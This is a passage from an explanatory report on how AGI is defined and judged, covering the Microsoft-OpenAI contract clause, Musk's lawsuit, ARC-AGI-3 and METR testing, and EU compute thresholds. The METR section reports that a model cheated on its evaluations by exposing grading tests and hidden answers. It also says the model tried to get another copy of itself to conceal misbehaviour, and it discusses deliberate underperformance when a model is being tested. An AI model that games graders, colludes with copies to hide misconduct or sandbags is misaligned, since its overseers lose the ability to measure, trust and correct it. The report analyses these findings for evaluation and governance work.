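The line may have been moving, too. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came out at a trial in 2026, gave the company a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion. California Insider reports that this target was to rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20 per cent a year until OpenAI met it. At 20 per cent a year, a sum doubles in about 3.8 years, so $92 billion would become roughly $191 billion after four, even before inflation. If the AGI condition followed what investors were owed, rather than a fixed $100 billion, OpenAI was chasing a threshold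 that rose by at least a fifth every year. The published accounts don't settle which it was. (Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected in court that the return could just as easily have been zero.)

### An expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft openly disagreed about how close AGI was. According to OODA Loop's summary of a press report, OpenAI's executives, including Sam Altman, believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Each company's forecast suited its interests, though both may have been sincere.

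OpenAI also wanted Microsoft's support for turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, so both sides had something to trade. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a deal under which an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to use OpenAI's technology and to offer OpenAI's models to programmers through its Azure cloud until AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

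Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This was the largest change ever made to the clause, since the 2019 terms had excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights. The remaining argument was mostly about exclusivity and payments. Nolan (2025) observed that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership, along with a stake of roughly 27 per cent.

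The panel protected Microsoft from a false declaration of AGI, since OpenAI could no longer end the payments just by making one. It offered much less protection if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it. Under the published terms, the panel's review began when OpenAI declared AGI, and nobody else had a stated right to start it. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted that the companies also did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

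Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so "prior to AGI being declared", it had to respect limits on computing power. An early declaration would still have saved OpenAI a great deal of money, but it would apparently also have freed its largest partner from those limits, whatever the panel later decided. Microsoft also had less to lose from a declaration than before. Because it owned 27 per cent of OpenAI, it would in effect get back perhaps 27 cents of each dollar that OpenAI stopped paying it and lose the other 73.

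On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had arrived had not changed. They did not publish the definition.

### Two dates instead

The arrangement lasted two more months, until OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer shares its own revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft published the same terms, and neither announcement mentions AGI or a panel.

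| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What a finding of AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licences would not cover the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, perhaps in addition to the 2019 test | OpenAI's board, by its own description | The same |
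| October 2025 | Undisclosed | An expert panel, after OpenAI declared AGI | Microsoft would lose exclusivity, revenue payments and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | No definition announced | Nobody | Nothing announced: payments end in 2030 and the licence in 2032 |

Some pages still describe the panel as if it could be called on to verify AGI. Lockwood, for example, writes in notes on the partnership that AGI changes the agreement once the panel verifies it, which was accurate for October 2025. The April terms replaced the conditions on revenue and exclusivity, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, concluded that the "until AGI" provision was gone. Willison reached the same conclusion but added "as far as I can tell". His caution was reasonable, because the April announcement does not mention the separate deadline for research methods, which had also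 depended on the panel. The best evidence that this deadline was gone too is Brockman's statement in September that no contractual trigger remained.

Once the clause was gone, Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would cut off its income. OpenAI lost the chance to stop paying early, but its total payments were now capped. Its revenue share is reportedly 20 per cent, and the cap is $38 billion, according to a report from The Information cited by GeekWire. OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. If its revenue averaged $100 billion a year, it would pay $20 billion a year and reach the cap in a little under two years. Leaving aside the schedule of payments, the old terms would have been cheaper only if the panel had verified AGI sooner than that. An executive who was confident about AGI but less confident about the panel might well have accepted the cap.

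The immediate cause of the clause's end seems to have been cloud computing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI planned to offer products through Amazon's cloud, Microsoft worried that this would breach its contract, and Altman and Nadella negotiated a way out. Microsoft also had less reason to insist on exclusivity. Foley quotes an analyst who thought it was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic, a rival developer. The difficulty of defining AGI was still a good reason to want a date instead. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters column, compares the problem to an American judge's remark that he knew obscenity when he saw it.

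The dates solved the measurement problem because everyone can agree on when 2030 begins. But they did nothing to keep AGI out of commercial use, the original purpose, which the companies had already abandoned in October. Two firms can agree to drop a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient for both of them, and the public had no part in these negotiations.

### The announcement without a declaration

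Four months later, OpenAI's president, Brockman, told journalists at the briefing for GPT-6 Astra that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that when someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

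OpenAI itself did not go that far. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim to AGI in the launch materials. Tech Trenches pointed out that the materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. No other OpenAI test comes closer to the charter's definition of AGI, though a high score would not have proved that Astra met it.

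Altman had sounded much less impressed with the concept a few days earlier, when he told a podcast that AGI was "at best" a "very poorly defined term" and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared AGI achieved twice in six months, the first time in March, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* recalls.

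Under the October 2025 terms, lawyers would have had to work out whether Brockman's personal opinion, given at a press briefing while he was president, counted as OpenAI declaring AGI, and perhaps whether to convene the panel. By September, his remarks had no effect under the contract. They didn't require a decision from governments either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

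OpenAI did not declare AGI when a verified declaration would have saved it billions. Its president made the claim only after the direct contractual reward had gone. This timing doesn't fit the simplest cynical explanation, that OpenAI would declare AGI as soon as doing so was profitable. Astra may really have been much better than earlier models. OpenAI may also have held back earlier because a declaration with money at stake would have started a dispute with its most important partner, and a panel of experts might have publicly rejected the claim. In either case, attaching a large consequence to the term seems to have made OpenAI more careful about using it, which is a problem for anyone hoping that developers will volunteer the information.

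### Musk asks a court to decide

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, had tried to use the clause from outside the company. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, asking it to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and arguing that the model therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He also argued that OpenAI's board, which had changed after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, was too close to Microsoft to decide honestly whether a model was AGI.

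The usual worry was that OpenAI would declare AGI early, since it gained on paper from doing so. Musk alleged instead that AGI had been reached and the board would refuse to acknowledge it. He had his own interest, since he was building a competing company. His claim about GPT-4 was weak under the contract's definition. The model could pass difficult exams, but a person had to direct almost everything it did, and hardly anyone would have called it "highly autonomous" or let it take over most paid work. A judge would also have had to decide whether a court could overrule a board that had reserved the question for itself.

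No court ruled on the point, because Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024. He sued again in federal court that August. In its response, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4 as a step on the way to AGI. It opened the same filing by describing AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economic value. Chess programs have fit that description for decades. OpenAI's lawyers were summarising a mission rather than drafting a test, but a loose summary of AGI can cause trouble later.

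The federal case reached trial in spring 2026. Musk testified that the founders' early discussions of a profit-making arm had included another AGI trigger. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), investors' profits would have been limited, and the arm would have ceased to exist once AGI was "figured out". This consequence would have been far harsher than losing a licence, and the condition was even vaguer. But by the closing arguments in May, the dispute was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026), which jurors could decide without settling what AGI is.

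### Amazon's condition

Amazon may have been adding an AGI trigger to its own deal with OpenAI while Microsoft and OpenAI were moving away from theirs. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to the Reuters column in the Daily Star, The Information reported that money from Amazon could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. The wording of this condition has not been made public, nor has the name of anyone who would judge whether it had been met.

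OpenAI would want an early declaration under both deals, because it would have let OpenAI stop paying Microsoft and would bring in money from Amazon. Amazon might prefer a late declaration if it had come to regret the investment, or might not care much about the timing if it wanted the shares anyway.

Because a public listing would also satisfy this condition, it is more practical than one that depends on AGI alone. A listing has a known date and regulatory filings to prove it. If OpenAI lists its shares first, it and Amazon never need to agree on what AGI means. Otherwise, they face the same argument that Microsoft and OpenAI spent years failing to settle. The report also seems to conflict with Brockman's remark that no contractual trigger remained, although he was answering a question about Microsoft. Either he meant only the Microsoft agreement, or the Amazon condition had lapsed, or the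 report was wrong.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 before the company had any deal with Microsoft, contains a more radical trigger. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. The charter also says that OpenAI will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", a line quoted in Silicon Republic's *Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI to develop Azure technologies* (2019), but that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps somebody else do so.

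The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but it gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. This condition is well designed in one respect, since it would take effect before AGI exists, while help could still make a difference. But the charter doesn't specify whose forecast counts. On the Metaculus dates given earlier, a rival might meet the two-year test for "weakly general AI" and fail it for the stricter version. The forecast would also have to be for one particular project, which is harder than forecasting when anyone will succeed. Someone must then decide whether the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the charter offers no measure for either. By default, OpenAI would make all these judgements, and it would have to conclude that a competitor it trusted was ahead.

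The text was still in place in April 2026, and Willison reports that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI has never publicly named a project that met the condition. The nearest thing to using the clause came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which had just dismissed Altman, approached Anthropic about a merger, according to press reports at the time. Anthropic declined. Those reports concerned a leadership crisis and did not show that the board believed Anthropic was within two years of AGI.

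Somebody could make a decent case that Anthropic met the charter's condition in 2026. Former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as a stated priority, and Foley quotes an analyst who thinks it is "arguably" the industry leader. A commercial lead doesn't show that Anthropic is close to AGI, though, and OpenAI could dispute both the lead and the safety record. OpenAI could also cite Brockman's opinion to avoid the commitment, since no other project can come close to AGI before OpenAI does if OpenAI has already built it. An executive's casual remark about the AGI era has no effect under the Microsoft contract, but taken literally it would cancel the most demanding commitment in the charter.

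Even if OpenAI sincerely wanted to keep the promise, doing so would be much harder now than in 2018 because it has shareholders, customers and payments to make through 2030. The charter does not specify whether "stop competing" means halting the training of new models, closing products or handing over staff and computers. Competition authorities might also object to two leading companies agreeing not to compete.

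### Profit as a share of world output

All of these triggers require somebody to recognise that AGI exists or is close. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 while working on AI governance at Oxford, instead uses as its trigger a company's profit as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company that signs one promises in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits for the general benefit. AGI is one way a company might earn that much, but the clause applies whatever the source of the profits.

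If world output is $110 trillion and the promise covers 20 per cent of annual profits above 1 per cent of that figure, the threshold is $1.1 trillion. A company that made a profit of $2 trillion in a year would be $900 billion over the threshold and would owe $180 billion. These rates are only an illustration, but the threshold is far larger than the one in the Microsoft deal's profit test. That test used a total of $100 billion over many years, which is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of one year's world output.

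Setting the threshold as a share of world output also keeps it from becoming easier to reach as inflation or general growth raises the dollar value of the world economy. If that value doubled, the threshold would double too, whereas a fixed dollar figure would stay the same. Auditors check company profits and statistical agencies estimate world output, so most of the bodies needed to judge whether the threshold has been met already exist.

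The consequence of meeting a trigger matters as much as how the trigger is measured. Under the Microsoft clause, billions of dollars depended on a yes-or-no judgment of whether a system was AGI. In the example above, a company that earned $1 billion more than the threshold would owe only $200 million, so nobody would have much reason to fight over whether it had narrowly crossed the threshold. A company would still have reason to shrink its reported profits, by spending heavily on new data centres or by moving earnings to a business that had not signed, and the contract would need rules against that.

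The clause can use profit as its trigger because it is concerned with concentrated wealth, which profit measures fairly directly. The same trigger would be useless for safety, because it would not apply to a dangerous system that had earned no money, or to a very capable one whose owner had spent all the proceeds on building the next system.

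## Can tests or expert panels establish that AGI has been reached?

A rule about AGI needs some way to check whether AGI has been reached. In September 2026 the most prominent candidate test was ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games described earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on it, depending on which software ran the test.

### What the games measure

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then get through a series of increasingly hard levels. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the test, the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go" so that general knowledge would not help. They keep 110 of the 135 games private to stop developers training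 on them.

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a fairly good human player took by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a model spends thinking between moves does not affect its score.

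ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but no single person had to finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed that level. An AI that matches this baseline is therefore doing better than a typical member of the public, who would fail to finish some of the games.

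When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that controls a model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down any information it will need in later turns. The second, called the provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations to fit in the model's context window.

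ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered much more than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness. With the adapter and maximum effort, it took about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the standard harness.

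On the standard harness, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be noise, since ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than average several. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every run in the table cost more than that.

The score of 99.9 with the adapter is arguably a fairer comparison with people than the 62.7 on the standard harness. The people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, but a model on the standard harness loses its reasoning between moves. The standard harness is still the right one for comparing models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on it.

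ARC Prize originally ruled out harnesses for official scores because it feared that engineers would build their own solutions into them. That fear was reasonable, because a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. However, OpenAI's adapter contains no strategy for these games, and any developer can use the same features, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

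The comparison that spread most widely after the launch wrongly set Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved with a different harness, against the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard one. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is still a large improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the mistake.

ARC Prize doesn't think that either score proves AGI, and it said before Astra existed that even a perfect score would not. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games test one kind of skill, in small worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize designed the series to find remaining gaps between AI and people. A low score is evidence of a gap, but there may still be gaps that the games don't detect after a perfect score. OpenAI's launch page quotes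 the president of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", which is a claim only about performance on this test.

TNW reports that Nvidia has since built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. If clearing ARC-AGI-3 proved AGI, Nvidia would have turned Opus 5 into AGI without changing the model. Someone who tests whole systems, as Burnell and colleagues propose, might accept that in principle. But if a contract referred only to "the model", it would be unclear whether a result that depended on the harness counted.

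### Eleven hours or 270

ARC Prize could tell when a model had won a game, but METR found it harder to decide what counted as success when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives models more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

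Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. It hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would grade it with, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
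- Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the last figure at nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. There is some case for counting the cheating as success, since breaking into a grading system takes skill, but it isn't the skill METR was trying to measure.

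A rule that took effect at a horizon of 40 hours would apply to Sol on the second and third calculations but not the first. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied mostly on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That conclusion was probably right, but it rested on expert judgement rather than METR's own measurement.

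METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. A model that can detect when it is being tested could do worse on purpose, though METR's evidence doesn't show that Sol did. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, but that is different from hiding an ability. METR worries that if a later model misbehaves much less, nobody will know whether it has improved or has learned to avoid detection. A low score on an AGI test would be just as ambiguous, because the model might lack the ability or might be hiding it.

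A developer who wanted a low score could get one without the model's help. It could choose the standard harness and low effort, then report that Astra had scored 17.5 per cent.

### How benchmarks wear out

ARC Prize built the first two versions of its benchmark to resist memorisation, with unique puzzles and a private test set. The first lasted from 2019 to 2024. ARC Prize now believes that leading models have been trained on so many similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended this, that neither version measures what it used to. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of puzzles in the same style, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. ARC Prize cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's numbering of colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The model had evidently seen ARC puzzles before,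 but it is harder to tell how much that raised its score.

ARC Prize watches for such leaks by comparing scores on the public and private games. Interpreting a gap between the scores requires knowing which games are harder, and for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark the published descriptions conflict. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while the current testing policy describes them as harder than the private games used for commercial models.

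Tests also contain mistakes. Sol could cheat partly because METR's tasks had bugs. Epoch AI, the research group behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, issued a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. By September OpenAI was reporting that Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of that version, so the benchmark could measure almost no further progress.

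A rule that names a specific benchmark may therefore refer to an obsolete one by the time the rule is needed. Naming "the latest version" avoids this but lets whoever writes the benchmark move the legal threshold.

High scores may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra did worse than Sol on its version of GDPval, the test of tasks from 44 occupations. TNW's figures suggest a drop of about 80 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, Sol's work would win about 61 per cent of direct comparisons. Astra gained a similar amount on long knowledge-work tasks, so it wasn't worse at every kind of work. But in OpenAI's own results, it scored only 41.4 per cent on a test of multistep business workflows, which is hard to reconcile with the end of most paid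 employment.

Combining many tests into one index doesn't establish whether AGI has been reached. At launch, Astra was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index. On version 5 of the index, it was eight points ahead, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The change in the tests probably explains most of this 13-point swing.

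### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose somebody does build a good test, which correctly passes 90 per cent of models that are AGI and wrongly passes 10 per cent of those that are not. If companies release 20 models a year, none of them AGI, it will raise an average of two false alarms a year (20 × 0.1). The chance that all 20 models correctly fail is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 88 per cent.

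A rule could instead require a model to pass two such tests, or allow either to be enough:

| Rule | False-alarm rate per model | Expected false alarms a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of detecting a real AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 2 | 88% | 90% |
| Must pass both tests | 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 81% |
| Must pass either test | 19% | 3.8 | 99% | 99% |

Requiring both tests makes false alarms much rarer but nearly doubles the chance of missing a real AGI, from 10 to 19 per cent. Requiring both may suit a contract under which a partner loses a licence. If the trigger is meant to prevent a catastrophe, drafters might prefer the last row and treat each alarm as a reason to inspect more closely.

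The figures in the rows with two tests hold only if the tests err independently. Real tests probably don't, because the same training data may let a model wrongly pass two tests of reasoning. If the second test wrongly passes half of the models that the first wrongly passes, the joint false-alarm rate is 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64 per cent. The calculation also treats the results for the 20 models as independent, although many of the models are closely related. If their errors cluster, the expected number of false alarms stays the same, but more years have none.

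Even when the procedure is correct, a positive result is uncertain if AGI is rare. If one real AGI joins the 20 other models, a single test produces on average 0.9 true positives and two false positives, so about 31 per cent of positive results are right. Requiring a positive result on both tests raises this to about 80 per cent.

All this assumes each model takes the test once. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. If a developer gets five independent attempts and reports the best, the false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 41 per cent. A rule therefore has to set the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result.

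The 10 and 90 per cent figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because there is no undisputed AGI to check a test against.

### Who should decide?

Someone has to choose the tests and interpret the results. The main candidates for this role differ in their incentives, their access to information, their speed and what happens if the evidence is unclear.

| Adjudicator | Incentives | Access | Speed | Burden of proof |
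|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gains or loses directly from the verdict | Complete | Immediate | Whatever it chooses |
| Panel chosen by the parties | Members may favour whoever appointed them | What the contract grants | Probably weeks or months | Usually on the party claiming AGI |
| Regulator | Fears blame, and may face political pressure | Can be compulsory, if the law provides for it | Probably months | Set by law, in either direction |
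| Independent auditor | Needs developers' cooperation, and sometimes their money | Negotiated | Days or weeks | Reports findings and need not give a verdict |
| Court | Little stake in the result | Can order disclosure and hear experts | Often years | Usually on whoever sues |

The developer knows the most about its own system but is the hardest judge to trust. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back. The ARC-AGI-3 score also rose from 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists to above 99.9 on the live page. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6 as the result at maximum effort and 99.9 as the result at high effort, which suggests that both scores were real and that OpenAI swapped one run for a better one. An adjudicator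 should not select results in this way.

Independent auditors depend on the companies they examine. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warns the public not to treat its work as formal oversight. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, though it discloses them and bars staff with an interest in a company from decisions about it. Three outside academics review its methods but not individual results.

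A panel can weigh evidence that no fixed test covers, as METR's staff did with Sol. But it still needs a definition, because experts who disagree about what AGI is will disagree about whether it has arrived. The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025 never had to deal with this problem in public. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed the claims about Astra within a week of its launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Jensen Huang nor Greg Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. A panel ruling on their claims would have had to supply all three.

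Courts are more independent but too slow to be the first to decide. Elon Musk's federal case against OpenAI took more than a year and a half to reach trial, and by then GPT-4, the model he had called AGI, was long out of date.

A regulator can compel a company to hand over a model and can act without waiting for a lawsuit, much as the European Commission can designate models for extra duties. It may lack staff who can run the tests, but it can hire auditors. It is probably best for auditors to run the tests, a regulator to decide and a court to hear appeals.

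Whoever decides, the decision on a result as uncertain as Sol's would depend on which side had the burden of proof. Suppose a rule set its threshold at a time horizon of 20 hours. Under METR's usual scoring, Sol's interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, so the regulator would lose if it had to prove that Sol was over the threshold, as would OpenAI if it had to prove that Sol was under it.

### A framework for judging the claims

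In June 2026 Aguilera Briones published a framework for deciding whether a definition of AGI is fit for public verdicts. He grades each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- whether it gives a test that competent people could apply and agree on
- whether it requires breadth, so that a claimant can't pick favourable tasks
- whether it specifies if the system must act autonomously
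- whether it names a precise standard or comparison group
- whether its meaning stays stable over time, with revisions that don't apply to results already known.

He does not add the grades into a total, because a total would hide the disagreements. No definition gets a high grade on everything. The Hendrycks profile and Chollet's learning-efficiency definition do best, with three high grades and two partial grades each, while OpenAI's charter definition gets five partial grades.

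The more original part is a separate audit of the people behind a definition. It records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the rules. One organisation can write a benchmark, another can set the pass mark, and others can certify results and attach consequences to them. Aguilera Briones wants to keep these roles distinct because an interested party can control even a technically excellent test. He does not treat an interest as proof that a definition is wrong.

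ARC-AGI-3 shows why the stability criterion is useful. The launch paper said official scores would not use a harness, but ARC Prize added scores that used the provider adapter to its leaderboard when it published Astra's results. Although it labelled both scores clearly, a contract signed in April that referred to "the official ARC-AGI-3 score" would have become ambiguous in September, just when the parties needed to apply it.

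Aguilera Briones also worries about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in a Latin American index receive about 1.12 per cent of global AI investment while producing 6.6 per cent of world output, and they have little say in the benchmarks that others treat as standard. He wants them to be able to examine a foreign definition, contest it and refuse later changes, though he doesn't expect each of them to write its own.

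He acknowledges that the framework has had no independent validation. Nobody has tested whether other people using his criteria would reach the same grades or applied the framework to cases he didn't select, and no institution is known to have adopted it. He calls the result a plausibility argument and discloses that he would benefit professionally if the framework were adopted.

It also cannot determine whether Astra or any other system is AGI. It can help a legislature see what a proposed definition leaves open, but the legislature must still choose a definition and appoint someone to apply it. The grades are based on the assumption that the aim is a sound public verdict. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that drafters of a trigger meant to prompt early protective action could reasonably accept more false alarms and should weigh the criteria differently.

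## Why do laws in force measure training compute instead?

None of the main AI laws in force depends on whether a model is AGI. In the European Union, California and South Korea, a developer's heaviest duties depend largely on how much computing it used to train the model, and New York will follow in January 2027. A developer can count training operations without any theory of intelligence, but a regulator can't tell from the count what the model can do.

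### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, a far lower bar than AGI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10<sup>22</sup>, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

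A threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations is low. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The stricter rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Recital 111* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody has an agreed test for that either, so the legislators added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as amended to 27 July 2026, still has this figure.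 The compute counted includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

Suppose a company plans to use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, whichever comes first. Pinsent Masons notes that the legislators expected developers to know in advance, because training a large model takes so much planning. The company may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, perhaps because it is much less capable than the best models. The Commission then decides whether to accept that argument.

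The burden of proof is on the company. The extra duties apply from the day it crosses the threshold and end only when the Commission informs it that its argument has been accepted, so the company gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This lets the EU cover models that the threshold misses, but only if somebody notices them. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. The criteria for designation include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, and its reach, one marker of which is having 10,000 registered business users. A company must wait six months after a designation before asking for a reassessment, and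 must then give new reasons.

Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Openly released models that pose systemic risk lose the exemptions they would otherwise have. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million.

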